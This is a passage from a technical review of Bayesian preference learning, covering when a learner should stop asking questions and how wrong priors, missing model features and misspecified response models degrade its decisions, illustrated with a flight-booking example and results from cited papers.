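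Looking two questions ahead also widens the range of priors at which the learner asks. At a query cost of 0.5, the upper end of that range rises from 0.85 to about 0.92, so a somewhat overconfident learner is more likely to get an answer that corrects it.

These results all depend on the user's errors being independent. A user who misunderstands "time or money?" may misunderstand it again in the same way. If the second answer always repeated the first, it would add no information, and the plan would lose the whole 0.59 it spends on questions. Rewording the second question is safer than repeating the first.

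### Planning the whole interview

Boutilier treats the interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for acting in stages when the true state is hidden. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step the learner either asks a question, which costs something and yields an answer, or makes a decision, which ends the process and yields that decision's utility. The value of holding a belief b is

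V(b) = max { EU(best decision, b), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ P(r | q, b) · V(b_r) ] }

where EU is expected utility, c(q) is the cost of question q, the sum runs over its possible answers r, and b_r is the belief after answer r. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The learner stops when the first term in the braces is at least as large as the second.

V appears on both sides because the value of an answer includes the value of any later questions. Replacing V(b_r) with the expected utility of the best immediate decision and setting γ to 1 gives the one-step rule. The discount factor also acts as a query cost. With γ = 0.95, as in one of Boutilier's examples, it would add about 0.45 to the stated cost of each question in the booking example.

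Boutilier illustrates the difference with seven outcomes. Six are arranged in a circle. The user strongly likes two neighbouring ones, with utilities between 0.9 and 1, and dislikes the other four. The six possible pairs are equally likely. For each pair, one decision gives each of its two outcomes a 50% chance. A seventh decision guarantees the seventh outcome, a safe one worth between 0.7 and 0.8.

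The safe decision has an expected utility of 0.75. If the learner asks about one outcome and finds that the user likes it, two pairs remain possible, and the better gamble has an expected utility of only 0.725. No single answer changes the decision, so a learner that looks just one question ahead asks nothing. But two or three error-free answers are enough to identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95, for a total query cost of 0.04 to 0.06 at Boutilier's rate of 0.02 per question. His planner, which also allows for a 3 per cent error rate, does ask questions.

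Boutilier computes V in advance for all beliefs of a given form, so a designer can change the prior by starting from a different belief, but has to compute V again if the cost changes. In a problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the main computation took about 38 hours on a desktop computer of the time, while choosing the next question during an interview took only hundredths of a second.

The results were preliminary. Because the beliefs are continuous, Boutilier had to approximate V with a quadratic function, and the learner often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. In the seven-outcome problem, it sometimes kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to decide. This was probably because the approximate values were inconsistent with one another by about 0.025 on average, more than the 0.02 cost of a question. Errors of that size prevent a planner from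 reliably determining whether one more question is worth asking. For small problems like the booking example, looking two questions ahead captures most of the benefit without this difficulty.

### Tests of stopping times

Bıyık and colleagues (2019) tested the net-information-gain rule in four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object and reaching with a robot arm. To choose ε, the constant part of the query cost, they first simulated 100 users. For each user, they found the first point at which the match between learned and true weights had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three queries in a row, and recorded the ε that would have made the best question's net gain zero at that point. They then used the average of these values as ε for 100 new simulated users.

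With this cost, the learner stopped close to its highest cumulative net gain in all four tasks. Results were similar when every question cost the same. The rule therefore works consistently across simulated users. But the researchers chose the cost to produce a sensible stopping time, using the true weights, which no real learner has. A designer would want to measure the cost first and let it determine the stopping time.

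The test involved no real users, and it measured success as information minus cost, the same quantity that the rule maximises. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a longer or shorter session would have served users better. The learner also chose its questions one at a time throughout, so the simulations could not show what it might have gained from a plan like the one in the counterexample.

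A harder test compares the learner's stopping time with the best one in hindsight. *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling* (Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn, 2018; first published in 2008) makes this comparison for a program that pays for labels to train a classifier. It defines the total cost as the classifier's error rate plus γ for each label, where γ is now the price of a label. The paper's algorithm forecasts how the error will fall with more labels by mixing three families of curves, which approach a final error rate at different speeds. It uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the curves that fit the errors so far. The algorithm stops when the forecast improvement is worth less than the cost of the labels needed to achieve it.

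They compared this with an "oracle" that picked the best stopping time by looking at the test data. They used 569 breast-cancer cases and 4,601 emails, with a wide range of label prices. As labels became cheaper, both methods bought more of them, at a similar rate. The algorithm usually stopped earlier than the oracle. On the breast-cancer data, its extra total cost was at most 2 to 5 times the oracle's total cost in most runs. On the emails, the extra was about half the oracle's total cost. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the oracle could take advantage of chance dips in the error that no forecast can predict. The small breast-cancer test sets also made the comparison noisier.

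The prior affected the early decisions most. At prices above 0.03 per label, it made the algorithm stop immediately, before the data could correct the forecast. A wrong prior can also make a preference learner stop before it collects the data that would correct the prior.

The choice of stopping rule also changed how useful active learning appeared. When the program chose half of its labels actively, the oracle reached its lowest error with about 1,300 emails, compared with 2,400 chosen at random. Once the program had to decide for itself when to stop, the total costs of the two methods mostly did not differ significantly. Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn caution that this result may be specific to their datasets and algorithms.

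### When one step is enough

In one well-known problem, a one-step comparison gives the best possible stopping time. A searcher faces several boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it, and may keep the best prize found. Each box has a fair value g, chosen so that the expected excess of its prize over g equals the fee. If a box costs 1 to open and is equally likely to hold 10 or 0, its fair value is 8, because half of 10 − 8 is 1. Weitzman proved in 1979 that the searcher should open boxes from highest fair value to lowest and stop when the best prize so far is at least as large as the fair value of every unopened box.

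This works because the prizes are independent. Opening one box reveals nothing about the others, so the searcher never opens a box just to find out which one to open next. Query A in the counterexample has that purpose. Such queries are common in preference learning, because one answer changes the learner's beliefs about many outcomes.

Xie and colleagues extend the rule to Bayesian optimisation, where the result of one test carries information about others. They recompute the fair values after each test and stop when no remaining test has an expected improvement greater than its cost. They don't claim that the rule is still optimal in this setting, but they prove that the expected total of costs and remaining loss is no higher than if the search had stopped after the first test. This holds because the rule allows a further test only if its expected improvement exceeds its cost.

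The same argument applies to a preference learner that uses net value of information. It asks only questions that it expects to be worth more than they cost, so by its own prior and response model, it never expects to do worse than if it had acted at once. A one-step rule can still make the learner stop too early.

The proof also limits expected spending, so a designer can use it to turn a budget into a query cost. Let B be the budget, C the cost of the first test, and U the expected gap between the first result and the best possible one. If the designer multiplies all costs by U/(B − C), expected spending stays within B. Without a budget, Xie and colleagues treat the exchange rate between cost and benefit as part of the problem's definition. For example, someone willing to spend 1,000 seconds to improve accuracy by 0.01 has set the rate at 0.00001 per second. This avoids the circularity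 of the 2019 simulations, in which the desired stopping time determined the cost.

In a benchmark of 35 neural-network tuning tasks, the rule ranked among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 tasks, depending on the cost and on how the program chose its tests. But in a second benchmark, two simple rules that stop when recent tests have brought little or no improvement had lower total costs than it did on two of three image datasets.

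The stopping rule worked reliably only with a method of choosing tests that also weighs expected improvement against cost. With such a method, it stopped before the 200-test limit in 584 of 600 runs, but it often failed to stop with two other methods.

A preference learner can have this mismatch if it chooses questions by information gain but decides when to stop by value of information. In the earlier case, where the airline assigns the seats and p is 0.7, the question about time is worth 2. Each question costs 0.5, so the learner keeps asking. But it asks the seat question first because that question is more informative, and so incurs a cost of 0.5 for an answer it cannot use.

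Early in a search, the model's estimates change so much that any rule may stop by accident. Xie and colleagues therefore ruled out stopping during the first 20 tests, and in harder problems they averaged the stopping signal over 20 tests. This remedy does not transfer easily to people. In the 2019 studies, users answered only 15 questions from each method, so neither method would have completed a 20-question waiting period.

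## How much harm does a wrong prior do?

A wrong prior can make a learner ask too little or too much. In the booking example with a query cost of 0.5, a learner using the one-step rule asks only if its prior probability that a user cares about time is between 0.15 and 0.85. If it assumes that 95 per cent of users care about time when the true share is 60 per cent, it never asks, books the fast ticket for everyone, and earns 6 per user on average. With the correct prior, it would ask each user one question, follow the answer, and earn 8.5 after the query cost. If it instead assumes 50 per cent when the true share is 95 per cent, it asks every user a question and earns 8.5, when booking the fast ticket for everyone without asking would have earned 9.5.

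Overconfidence therefore leads to a loss of 2.5 per user here, and underconfidence to a loss of 1. Half of that 1 is the query cost, and the other half comes from users who answer wrongly. The learner makes the wrong booking for 10 per cent of users if it follows every answer, but for only 5 per cent if it ignores the answers.

| True share who care about time | Earnings with the correct prior | Earnings if the learner assumes 95% | Earnings if the learner assumes 50% |
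|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 60% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 40% | 8.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

The underconfident learner earns 8.5 whatever the true share, because its bookings depend only on the answers. Its loss can't exceed 1.5, which is the query cost plus a 10 per cent chance of losing 10. The overconfident learner can lose the full 10. (In the 80 per cent row, the correct prior earns 9.0 because the learner asks again after a surprising answer.)

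Overconfidence is the worse error only when the query cost is small relative to the stakes. In the two opening cases, with a query cost of c, the overconfident learner loses 3 − c and the underconfident one loses 0.5 + c. These losses are equal at a cost of 1.25, and at a cost of 2 underconfidence is worse, with a loss of 2.5 against 1. Less reliable answers also make overconfidence less harmful relative to underconfidence, because the overconfident learner loses less by not asking.

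Many errors in the prior do no harm. A learner that assumes 50 per cent when the truth is 60 asks the same question and makes the same booking as one with the correct prior. But near a threshold, a tiny error can cause a large loss. If the true share is 84 per cent, a learner with the correct prior asks and earns 9.06, while one that assumes 86 per cent doesn't ask and earns 8.4. The gap is this large because the one-step rule ignores the value of follow-up questions. For a learner that planned the whole interview, asking and booking would have nearly equal expected value at its own threshold, so a small error there would do little harm.

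### When answers correct a prior

With enough answers, the prior stops mattering, and statisticians say the data "wash out" the prior. In the booking example, three true answers outweigh even a prior that gives the wrong preference a probability of 0.99. The prior's effect on the odds stays the same size however long the interview lasts, while the evidence from the answers grows on average.

Something similar holds for continuous weights. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) analyses a learner with a Gaussian prior that acts repeatedly and observes noisy rewards. The bound on its total loss has two main parts. One depends on the width of the prior but, apart from logarithmic factors, not on the number of rounds. The other grows with the square root of the number of rounds and barely depends on the width. A wide prior therefore adds a one-off loss at the start.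 The analysis assumes that the prior is correct, so it covers the harm from a vague prior but not from a wrong one.

A wrong prior stops mattering only if it gives the truth some probability and the learner keeps getting answers about whatever the prior got wrong. An active learner may not get those answers, because it can stop asking, as the overconfident booking learner does, or ask about other things. For example, the learner that is evenly split on the ticket and 95 per cent sure that the user wants a window seat asks about the ticket first if it ranks questions by information gain. It asks about the ticket again after the first answer, because that question still gains 0.21 bits, against 0.12 for the seat question. If the two answers agree, asking about the ticket again would gain only 0.03 bits, so the seat question is next. But at a query cost of 0.15 bits, the learner stops before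 asking it and never finds out if the user wants the aisle.

A learner may also run out of time to correct a wrong prior. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, note that over a very long run a prior needs only a "grain of truth", a tiny probability on the true state of affairs. They contrast this with a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a new visitor leaves. Preference learners that ask 10 or 15 questions are in much the same position, so the harm a prior does before the answers correct it matters most.

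### A bound on the harm to question choice

Researchers have long studied how priors affect Bayesian conclusions, but the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) finds much less work on how they affect the choice of what to observe. Cuong, Ye and Lee (2016), in *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification*, proved the most direct results. Their learner has a fixed pool of questions, and a hypothesis h is a complete list of the answers a user would give to all of them. Let p₀ be the true prior over hypotheses and p₁ the one the learner uses. They measure the error by the ℓ1 distance,

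‖p₁ − p₀‖ = Σ |p₁(h) − p₀(h)|

which runs from 0 for identical priors to 2 for priors with nothing in common. In the booking example, the distance is 0.7 between priors of 0.95 and 0.6, and 0.9 between priors of 0.5 and 0.95. The larger error did less harm, so the distance can limit the harm but cannot predict it.

A utility function f gives the value of having asked a set of questions when h is true. It may itself depend on the prior, for instance if it measures how much probability the answers rule out. Cuong and colleagues require it to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that changing the prior by a distance D changes the utility by at most L·D, for some constant L. Let M be the largest value f can take. Finally, suppose that for any prior the algorithm receives, it finds a questioning plan worth at least a fraction α of the best plan under that prior. Theorem 1 then states that, with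 the wrong prior p₁,

true expected utility ≥ α · (best possible) − (α + 1)(L + M) · ‖p₁ − p₀‖

The proof bounds how much the expected utility of any fixed plan can change when p₁ replaces p₀. The utility function changes by at most L times the distance between the priors, and reweighting the hypotheses adds at most M times that distance, for a total of (L + M)·‖p₁ − p₀‖. The proof uses this bound twice. The best plan under the true prior p₀ loses at most this much utility when evaluated under p₁, and the best plan under p₁ is at least as good as that plan. The algorithm finds a plan with at least a fraction α of the best utility under p₁, which multiplies the loss by α. Evaluating the chosen plan under p₀ can then lower its utility by the full bound again, which gives the factor α + 1.

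Theorem 2 covers the worst case over users rather than the average. Its penalty is (α + 1)L·‖p₁ − p₀‖. It doesn't include M because a minimum over hypotheses doesn't weight them by probability.

Cuong and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to the maximum Gibbs error rule, which picks the question with the largest value of 1 − ΣP². This is the averaging form of volume removal. The utility is the share of prior probability that the answers rule out, for which L and M are both 1. The rule achieves α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the guarantee becomes

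true expected utility ≥ 0.63 · (best possible) − 3.26 · ‖p₁ − p₀‖

Even if the best plan achieved the maximum utility of 1, the right-hand side would reach zero at a distance of 0.632/3.264, or about 0.19, and the result guarantees nothing beyond that. With only two types of user who never err, the best plan rules out at most half the probability on average, so the limit falls to about 0.10. This is roughly the distance between a prior that gives one type a probability of 0.50 and a prior that gives it 0.55.

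Ordinary errors easily exceed these limits. If a single weight has a Gaussian prior and the designer misplaces its mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, the distance is 0.20. With 15 independent weights, each misplaced by a tenth of a standard deviation, it is 0.31. The distance between the resulting priors over answers can be smaller, because many weight vectors lead to the same answers. Still, the theorem is best read as showing that a small error cannot cause great harm, and it is of little use for judging the errors a designer is likely to make.

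### A utility that breaks the guarantee

Without Lipschitz continuity, even a perfect planner can fail because of an arbitrarily small error in the prior. Cuong and colleagues show this in Theorem 3, using an example with four hypotheses and two questions, of which the planner can ask only one.

| Hypothesis | Answer to question 0 | Answer to question 1 | True prior | Assumed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
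| h₁ | No | No | ½ | ½ − δ |
| h₂ | Yes | No | ½ | ½ − δ |
| h₃ | No | Yes | 0 | δ |
| h₄ | Yes | Yes | 0 | δ |

The utility in their example is the number of hypotheses with nonzero probability that the answer rules out. Under the assumed prior, either question always rules out two, so a perfect planner may choose question 1. But every real user answers "no" to question 1, which rules out none of the hypotheses that are actually possible. Question 0 would have ruled out one. This can happen even though the distance between the priors is only 4δ, which can be arbitrarily small, because the utility counts a one-in-a-million hypothesis as much as a likely one. A booking learner with this utility might ask every customer about a very rare need, such as travelling with a cello.

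Theorem 1 does not cover information gain either. The theorem assumes Lipschitz continuity, which implies an upper limit, but the information in an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, which has none. This matters less than in the cello case, since entropy changes only slightly when a hypothesis of tiny probability appears. For error-free questions with two possible answers, information gain and Gibbs error rank the questions identically, so the 0.19 limit also applies to an information-gain learner if its success is measured by the probability it rules out.

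### How many extra questions?

Theorem 4 concerns a learner that keeps asking until only one hypothesis remains. If no user ever needs more than K questions, then

expected questions ≤ α · (fewest possible) + (α + 1) · K · ‖p₁ − p₀‖

where α is now 1 for a perfect planner and larger for others. With K = 10 and a distance of 0.1, a perfect planner asks at most two extra questions on average. For the practical rule that Cuong and colleagues consider, generalized binary search, α is 1 + ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability in the assumed prior. With 16 equally likely hypotheses, α is 3.8. The bound then allows 15 questions even with a correct prior, when four well-chosen ones could be enough, so it gives no useful limit in a problem of this size.

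There is no such result for the worst case. If the true prior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, a learner that knows this asks no questions, but a learner that gives every hypothesis some probability may have to query the whole pool. The theorem also doesn't cover stopping too early, because its learner stops only when it is certain. A wrong prior can make this learner ask unnecessary questions, but it cannot cause the 2.5 loss in the booking example.

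### Tests with different prior variances

Cuong and colleagues also ran the Gibbs error rule on 14 classification tasks. Seven involved sorting newsgroup posts by topic, and seven came from a standard collection that includes medical and census data. The learner used logistic regression with a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weights, began with 10 random examples, and chose more until it had 150. The score is the area under its accuracy curve, out of 100, averaged over 100 runs.

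| Prior variance | Average score, newsgroup tasks | Average score, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.4 | 77.1 |
| 10 | 82.5 | 76.4 |
| 1 | 79.0 | 74.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

Similar priors gave similar scores, as the theorems would suggest, and active learning beat random sampling at every variance when both used the same prior. Across the thousandfold range of prior variances, the score varied by 10 points on the newsgroup tasks and 4 on the others. The effect differed greatly between tasks. The learner's score for telling posts about guns from posts about the Middle East fell from 80.7 with the widest prior to 66.8 with the narrowest, but all four scores on the diabetes data were within about a point. The narrowest prior did worst on 12 of the 14 tasks, which fits the booking example, where too much confidence did more harm than too little.

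Nobody knows the true prior for these datasets, so the tests measure how sensitive the results are to the choice of prior but cannot confirm the bound. The prior affected both which examples the learner chose and how it fitted them, and the scores don't separate the two effects. Cuong and colleagues then combined several priors in a mixture, which can make a learner less dependent on any one of them.

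Applying the theorems to preference learning raises further problems. They treat each hypothesis as a fixed list of answers, but real users sometimes err. If the list included those errors, ruling out a random slip would count as progress. The same flaw leads volume removal to select queries about identical options. Continuous weights are easier to handle, because any prior over weights implies a prior over answers to a finite pool of queries. The most important problem is that the utility in the Gibbs error result measures what the learner rules out, while the user cares about the final decision, which the learner makes with the same wrong prior.

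### The effect on rewards

Results on Thompson sampling come closer to measuring what the user loses. Thompson sampling is a method for learning by acting. For example, a service might repeatedly book trips for one user and see how satisfied she is with each. Before each booking, it draws one possible set of preferences at random from its current belief about her and books the trip that best fits them.

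Simchowitz and colleagues compared Thompson sampling under the correct prior and a wrong one, allowing noisy rewards and continuous priors. Over H rounds, they proved that the expected total rewards differ by at most

2 · H² · TV · B

where TV, the total variation distance, is half the ℓ1 distance, and B is the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions. The proof follows the two versions of the learner round by round. Averaged over what they may have seen so far, their beliefs differ by at most twice the distance between the priors, so in each round they choose differently with probability at most 2·TV. Over H rounds, the chance that they ever part ways is at most 2H·TV, and parting ways can cost at most H·B.

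The two totals can never differ by more than H·B, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). For 10 rounds, the ℓ1 distance must be below 0.1, which is even stricter than the 0.19 limit above. But the bound's growth with the square of H is unavoidable in the worst case, because Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss reaches about a quarter of the bound when there are many more actions than rounds.

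The result extends to any method whose choices shift by at most n times as much as its beliefs, but the bound is multiplied by n. This includes a sampled version of the knowledge gradient, which, like value of information, scores an action by how much its outcome would improve the next decision. With two actions and ten samples at each of its two stages, n is 460, so the bound is very loose. The one-step booking rule has no finite n, because an arbitrarily small change in belief can switch it from asking to not asking. This is why the step from 84 to 86 per cent could do so much harm.

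Errors in the prior about how rewards are correlated matter, as do errors about their averages. In a simulation with six actions in two correlated groups of three, Simchowitz and colleagues let the learner estimate its prior from earlier rounds of the task. When the learner estimated only the average rewards and assumed the actions were independent, its performance levelled off well below what it reached when it also learned the correlations.

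### A wrong prior can withhold its own correction

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied a simpler case with two actions and two possible worlds. Let p be the prior probability of the true world and T the number of rounds. In the worst case, the total loss compared with always taking the better action grows like

- √(T/p) when p is small
- √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

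Liu and Li proved matching upper and lower bounds. The upper bounds hold if no single outcome changes the odds too much. Cutting p from 0.5 to 0.005 multiplies the first expression by ten.

Their example for the small-p case shows how the harm arises. One action gives a reward half the time in both worlds, while the other gives a reward slightly more than half the time in the true world and slightly less in the false one. A learner with p = 0.05 tries the better action in only about one round in 20 at first. In the other 19 it learns nothing about which world it is in, because the first action behaves identically in both.

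Unlike the one-step booking learner, Thompson sampling keeps some chance of trying the neglected action, but that chance may not be enough. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) cites earlier proofs that the loss per round may never shrink to zero under the worst combination of prior and environment. The standard guarantees avoid this by assuming diffuse priors, under which the learner tries every action often enough. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) shows that if the prior excludes the truth altogether, the learner can settle on either of two wrong beliefs, depending on chance.

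Liu and Li's proof relies on a fact about Bayesian updating that also applies to preference learners. If the response model is correct, the expected value of 1/(probability of the truth) stays the same after each update. Suppose the user cares about money and the booking learner gives this a probability of 0.05, so the inverse is 20. With probability 0.9, the user says "money" and the learner's probability rises to 0.32, with an inverse of 3.1. With probability 0.1, she says "time" by mistake and it falls to 0.006, with an inverse of 172. The weighted average of the two inverses is still 20.

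Answers usually improve the learner's belief but occasionally make it much worse. If the learner starts with belief p in the truth, a standard inequality shows that the chance of that belief ever falling to 0.01 is at most 0.01/p. This bound is 2 per cent for a learner that starts at 0.5 and 20 per cent for one that starts at 0.05. A learner that stops once it reaches a set level of confidence will stop in these cases, before further answers can correct the error.

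### Does choosing questions make a wrong prior worse?

Choosing questions adaptively can work better than a fixed questionnaire, even though a wrong prior can misdirect the questions. *Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023) compared the two in simulated psychology experiments. In one, the learner estimated a test-taker's ability from 31 right-or-wrong answers, either choosing each item's difficulty by information gain or using a fixed list of 31 difficulties. Over 1,000 runs per condition, the adaptive learner with a wrong prior ended up giving the true ability a higher probability than a learner using the fixed list with the correct prior. Learners generally recovered faster from priors that were too wide than from wrong priors that were narrower.

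A simulation of how quickly people forget gave a more mixed result. Adaptive questions again beat a fixed schedule whenever both used the same prior. But the fixed schedule with the correct prior usually did better than adaptive questions with a prior that mixed up slow and fast forgetters. Adaptive questions sped up recovery from a bad prior but did not fully make up for it within 100 trials.

A wrong prior also makes the learner misjudge how much it will learn from a question. In the booking example, a learner that assumes a share of 95 per cent expects its belief to move by 0.12 bits if it asks. If the true share is 60 per cent, it will get the answer "money" three times as often as it predicts, and its belief will move by 0.25 bits on average. At a query cost of 0.2 bits, it would not ask. But larger movements do not always mean faster learning. In the ability test, the learner's belief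 moved more for low-ability test-takers than for high-ability ones, largely because the low-ability test-takers were guessing, and the learner did not learn their ability any faster.

Choosing questions actively did more harm when the learner had to decide between two theories, each with unknown parameters. The learner judges how well a theory explains an answer by averaging over its prior for those parameters. If that prior is wrong, the answer can count in favour of the wrong theory. An adaptive learner picks the questions that seem to separate the theories most sharply, so it gathers misleading evidence faster. Sloman and colleagues found that other ways of choosing questions did better in such cases.

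A preference learner faces the same danger when it needs to learn only one part of w but has to interpret answers using its beliefs about the rest. Suppose the booking learner starts with even odds between "time" and "money" and offers a fast ticket with a middle seat against a cheap one with a window seat. Some users choose purely by seat and take the window, while the others reliably choose by time or money. If the learner assumes that 10 per cent choose by seat, the answer "cheap" raises its belief in "money" to 0.91, and it stops asking. If the true figure is 60 per cent, its belief should be only 0.63, and another question would be worth asking.

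Active choice can also do lasting harm when no setting of the weights describes the user. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) defines active learning bias as the extra prediction error, relative to the best available model, that remains after training on self-chosen questions. For instance, when a learner fits a straight line to a curve, the points at the ends of the range appear most informative. If the learner chooses those points, the line fits the ends and misses the middle, whereas random points would have given a better fit across the whole range.

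They tested this on preferences, using 200 gambles that a simulated user could accept or refuse. The learner assumed that users follow expected utility theory, the textbook account of rational choice. When users did, adaptive and random questions led to the same final accuracy, but adaptive questions reached it faster. When users instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions than random ones over 1,000 runs of 100 questions each. The bias tended to grow with the mismatch between the theory and the user.

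Assuming noisier answers reduced the bias. In the line-fitting simulations, a tenfold increase in the assumed noise eliminated it. The benefit was nearly the same when the researchers kept the original questions and changed only the noise level used to interpret the answers, so almost all of it came from drawing weaker conclusions rather than from asking better questions. However, assuming more noise means that a learner whose model was already adequate will need more answers to reach the same confidence.

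## Which errors do further questions not correct?

Further questions can't correct a prior that gives the truth zero probability, though they can correct one that gives it a small probability if the learner keeps asking. They may also fail when the user cares about a feature that the model lacks, or when the response model is wrong about how the user's answers reflect their preferences. The posterior can narrow in all of these cases, so the learner may assign a probability near one to a false hypothesis and stop asking.

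### A prior that excludes the truth

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of each answer, so a reward function that starts at zero stays at zero. Take two weight vectors that the prior does allow, w₁ and w₂. With each answer, the log of the odds of w₁ against w₂ changes on average by

D(w₂) − D(w₁)

where D(w) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the user's actual answer probabilities and the ones that w predicts. It is zero for perfect predictions and grows as they get worse. As answers accumulate, the posterior therefore concentrates on whichever allowed weights predict the answers best, even if they predict them badly.

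Suppose the booking learner has to estimate what saving an hour is worth to the user. The true value is $60, but the prior allows only $10 and $30, with equal probability. The learner asks whether she would pay $20 more to save an hour. Its response model, which is logistic with β = 0.1 per dollar, predicts a "yes" with probability 0.27 if an hour is worth $10 and 0.73 if it is worth $30. At the true value of $60, the probability is 0.98. Each "yes" multiplies the odds on $30 by 2.7, so five in a row raise the learner's belief in $30 to 0.993, which is certain enough to end the interview under the earlier threshold of 0.1 bits.

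The learner must now decide whether to pay $45 more for a flight that saves an hour. It allows only two values for an hour, both below $45, so no answer or series of answers can change its decision, and the value of information is zero. Planning further ahead, which helped the booking learner at p = 0.9, does not help here. The user, who values an hour at $60, loses $15 of value on every such trip. If the prior had given $60 a probability of 1 in 1,000 and split the rest evenly between the other two values, five "yes" answers about the $45 flight would have raised the probability of $60 to 0.78.

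A learner can also assign zero probability to the true weights as it updates on answers. If its response model assumes that users never err, each answer rules out half the space of weights, and one mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true ones. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, a 2025 paper on learners that search a space of reward functions, lists mistakes, deliberate attacks and difficulty judging similar-looking trajectories as causes of false answers.

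### A feature missing from the model

Suppose the user cares only about which airport the flight leaves from, but the model contains only time and money. If the airport is unrelated to speed and price in the tickets she compares, her answers look random to the learner. Each answer still multiplies or divides the odds by nine, so the learner's belief drifts at random and eventually passes any confidence threshold short of certainty. A learner that stops when one preference leads by two answers asks four questions on average and ends up 98.8 per cent sure of a preference she does not have. Requiring a lead of three raises the average to nine questions and the learner's confidence to 99.9 per cent.

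If a traveler chooses flights by airport, and the fast flights usually leave from the airport she prefers, the learner will conclude that she cares about time. Its bookings will be right until a fast flight leaves from the other airport. More questions of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to detect a missing feature. Most learners assume a fixed value of β, the user's consistency. The robot in this paper infers β together with the weights, and it fixes the length of the weight vector at one so that length isn't confounded with β. If some weights explain what the person did, the robot's belief concentrates on those weights with a high β. If none do, it spreads over all the weights at the lowest values of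 β. The robot can stop and ask for clarification when the most probable β is below a set limit for every weight vector.

In one test, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot's model had three features: efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the robot correctly assigned low confidence to all weights.

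The method failed when participants started in a different position. Some participants who were keeping the robot away from their own body also kept it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The method also cast doubt on the model in a case where the model was adequate. Under the model, the best way to keep the cup near the table was to lower it immediately, but people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration appeared to fit poorly. Combining all 12 demonstrations resolved this.

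Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 other people to correct the arm by pushing it once. The estimated β was significantly higher when the model contained the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Even corrections aimed at a missing feature noticeably changed the known features, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from these corrections. Their robot updates less when its model is less likely to explain the correction.

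Comparisons make misfit harder to detect, because any single answer can be explained by some set of weights as long as the options differ in a known feature. Suppose the booking learner starts with a probability of 0.1 that neither time nor money explains the answers. After three answers of each kind, this probability rises to 0.70. But half of users who answer at random will give the same answer to the first two questions, which lowers the probability to 0.06. A short interview may therefore end before the misfit shows.

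The more recent method of Merker and colleagues can identify a badly taught feature only if the designer included it among the candidates, so this problem remains.

### A response model that misreads the answers

An error in the response model does the most harm when it reverses the meaning of the answers. Suppose the learner assumes that users answer "time or money?" correctly 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the learner reaches the right conclusion at different levels of actual user accuracy.

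| True accuracy of each answer | Right after one answer | Right at a lead of two | Right at a lead of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as assumed) | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 23% |

The learner's confidence is the same in every row and matches the figures in the top row. If users answer correctly 70 per cent of the time, the learner is overconfident, but more questions still help. If a user who cares about time says "money" 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because she wants to seem thrifty, more questions make the learner more confident and more often wrong.

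Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that in the worst case an arbitrarily small error in the response model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their learner observes demonstrations and picks the reward parameters θ that make them most probable. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a true model of the person that is as close as desired to the assumed one in KL divergence, yet the learner's squared error in θ is more than half of the largest possible.

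In their example, an action is a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). The learner sees one action, a = 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with such a θ greatly overrate a tiny range of actions around 1, which the learner's model of how people choose leaves out. The range is so narrow that this model is almost identical to the accurate one overall, but the only observed action falls inside it.

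This construction does not carry over directly to comparisons, because a distribution over two possible answers cannot have a narrow spike. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats, for example, limits the gap in the probability of either answer to 10 percentage points. An error of that size could not change a user's probability of answering correctly from 90 per cent to 40 per cent.

Hong and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result. Let θ* be the true parameters and θ̃ the ones the learner infers. If the log-probability of each action curves downward in θ at a rate of at least c, for both the true and the assumed model, then

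expected ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence between the two models at θ*)

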